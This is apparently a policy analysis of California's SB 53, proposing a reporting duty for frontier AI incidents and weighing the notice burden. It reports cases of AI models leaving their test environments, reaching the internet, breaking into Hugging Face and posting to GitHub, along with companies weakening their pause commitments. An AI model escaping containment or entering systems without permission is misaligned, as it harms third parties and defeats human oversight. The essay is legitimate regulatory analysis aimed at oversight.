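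Triggers that AI companies set for themselves have a mixed record. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company paused some internal work until it had stronger security. But KQED cites a Future of Life Institute index that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near their red lines. A company can rewrite its own trigger as it gets close to reaching it. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Requiring notice before the change would give officials a chance to object.

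The designs differ mainly in who has to act once the event has happened.

| Design | Who must act | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated rules | An agency | Pipeline rules workable 14 months after the Colonial attack | No final CIRCIA rule after more than four years |
| Sunset clause | Whoever renews the law | Yearly renewal improved the pipeline rules | Surveillance and information-sharing powers lapsed in disputes |
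| Required review | The legislature, if it chooses | No clear case yet | SB 53's review need not cover the incident definition |
| Standing investigator | The investigator, then a regulator | Found the cause of the Flight 800 crash | Twelve years from the crash to the rule |
| Dormant power | Whoever judges that the trigger has occurred | OpenAI paused some work on Astra | Four companies weakened their promises |

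The best way to define an incident seems to be to let an agency set the definition but write a strict default into the law, so that the law works even if the agency does nothing. An investigator is more useful for rare, complicated failures. An expiry date is better suited to emergency powers than to reporting duties, because if reporting lapses, legislators lose the record they need to judge the law.

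### Plans and exercises

A written plan does not ensure that staff recognise the emergency it describes. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had formal incident-response plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff, including protocols for AI safety. The institute found no public information on a comparable framework at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's leaders did not act on the signs that a team had noticed in May 2026, whatever thresholds the company's plan contained.

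Chatham House also recommends scenario exercises, based on interviews and earlier literature. This is evidence that participants value the exercises, but not that the exercises improve decisions. In 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, about a flu pandemic that began in China. Its draft report that October described confusion over who was in charge and shortages of medical supplies. COVID-19 exposed the same problems a few months later, which left little time to fix them.

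Testing a legal text takes fewer resources than rehearsing an emergency. Drafters can check each version of a clause against several different kinds of events, including some unrelated to its purpose, to see which ones it fails to cover.

### Rewriting one reporting duty

SB 53's duty to report a loss of control applies only if it causes death or bodily injury. The obvious repair is to delete that condition, but "loss of control" would then carry the whole weight, and a company could say that a model which escaped for an hour was never out of control. A clause built on observable acts leaves less to dispute:

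> A frontier developer shall notify the Office of Emergency Services within 72 hours after any employee learns that a frontier model, in training, testing or other internal use, has (a) entered another organisation's computer system without the owner's permission, or (b) left, without the developer's permission, an environment intended to contain it.

The words "internal use" exclude break-ins by criminals who use a released model, which could otherwise make up most of the reports. The phrase "the owner's permission" matters for Anthropic's three cases because the models treated the hacking as part of an authorised exercise. The table compares the rewritten clause with California's present law and with a version that only deletes the harm conditions.

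| Event | Present law | Harm conditions deleted | Part (a) | Part (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models reach the internet, May 2026 | No | Arguable | No | Yes |
| They break into Hugging Face, July | Disputed | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Another OpenAI model leaves its test environment and posts to GitHub | No | Arguable | Probably not | Yes |
| Anthropic's three misdirected tests | No | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
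| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | No | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | No | No | No | No |

Covering theft requires a separate change, deleting the harm condition from the category on model weights. The Fable 5 bypass would be covered only by adding another category for failed safeguards, with a severity scale to exclude trivial failures.

Part (a) would cover the July breach but give no warning of it, because OpenAI learned of its models' role only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Part (b) would have started the clock in late May, about six weeks before the models entered Hugging Face's accounts. It accounts for most of the preventive value and most of the burden.

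Anthropic's figures suggest at most about 62 cases under part (a) for every million test logs. If each of the five companies that the San Francisco Public Press lists as subject to the law ran a million tests a year, the state would receive about 310 notices a year. Nobody has published a rate for failed containment. If it were ten times the part (a) rate, the state would receive about 3,100 more notices a year, or 60 a week. One official could read them all, spending half an hour on each. Companies that run far more tests would need to combine similar events in one notice.

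The length of each report affects a company's workload more than the number of reports. At two hours a notice, 620 containment failures would take one company 1,240 hours a year to report, less than one full-time job. At 100 hours for a full account of each, they would take 62,000 hours, or about 34 jobs. Arnold and Llerena's two-step design avoids the larger workload by having a company send a short notice first and a thorough report later if officials ask. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page shows that the state already runs a confidential channel for such submissions.

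Two further changes would make the notices more useful. One is to state that a notice is not an admission of fault, a principle that Zhang and colleagues point out in the EU code. The other is to let the Office of Emergency Services warn organisations in danger, which SB 53 does not do. Warnings could leak details that help attackers, so officials would need to be able to issue an alert without describing the flaw.

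A duty that depends on what employees learn still gives a company a reason not to look. OpenAI addressed that problem on 21 August 2026, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, and to strengthen security throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's definition, which covers conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition resembles part (a), but "could" makes it wider. It would probably miss the GitHub post, and it would cover the events of May only if officials read "could" broadly.

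Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of computing power. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that rules requiring such safeguards could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he thought they might also be necessary. OpenAI had itself warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs. Limiting the monitoring duty to developers with more than $500 million in revenue would answer most of that objection, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

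OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, which ended without the change. At a hearing on 27 October, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan promised a package of bills (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 7 December she introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. According to her office's page on the act, the bill would widen the incident definition to include the summer's loss-of-control cases and cut the normal deadline to 24 hours, or one hour when lives are at imminent risk (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*). It would also require risk assessments before internal use, place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, and let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders.

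A 24-hour deadline is reasonable for a short notice but too short for an explanation. Arnold and Llerena think events like the Hugging Face breach may allow more relaxed timelines, and the EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Combining the measures in one package is a bigger risk than the deadline. OpenAI supports a wider incident definition in principle, and that change could probably pass alone. Embedded evaluators and emergency orders are likely to meet opposition like that which stripped audits from SB 53. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will probably decide. Supporters have reason to ask for everything while the breach is still fresh, but the fate of SB 1047 is a discouraging precedent.
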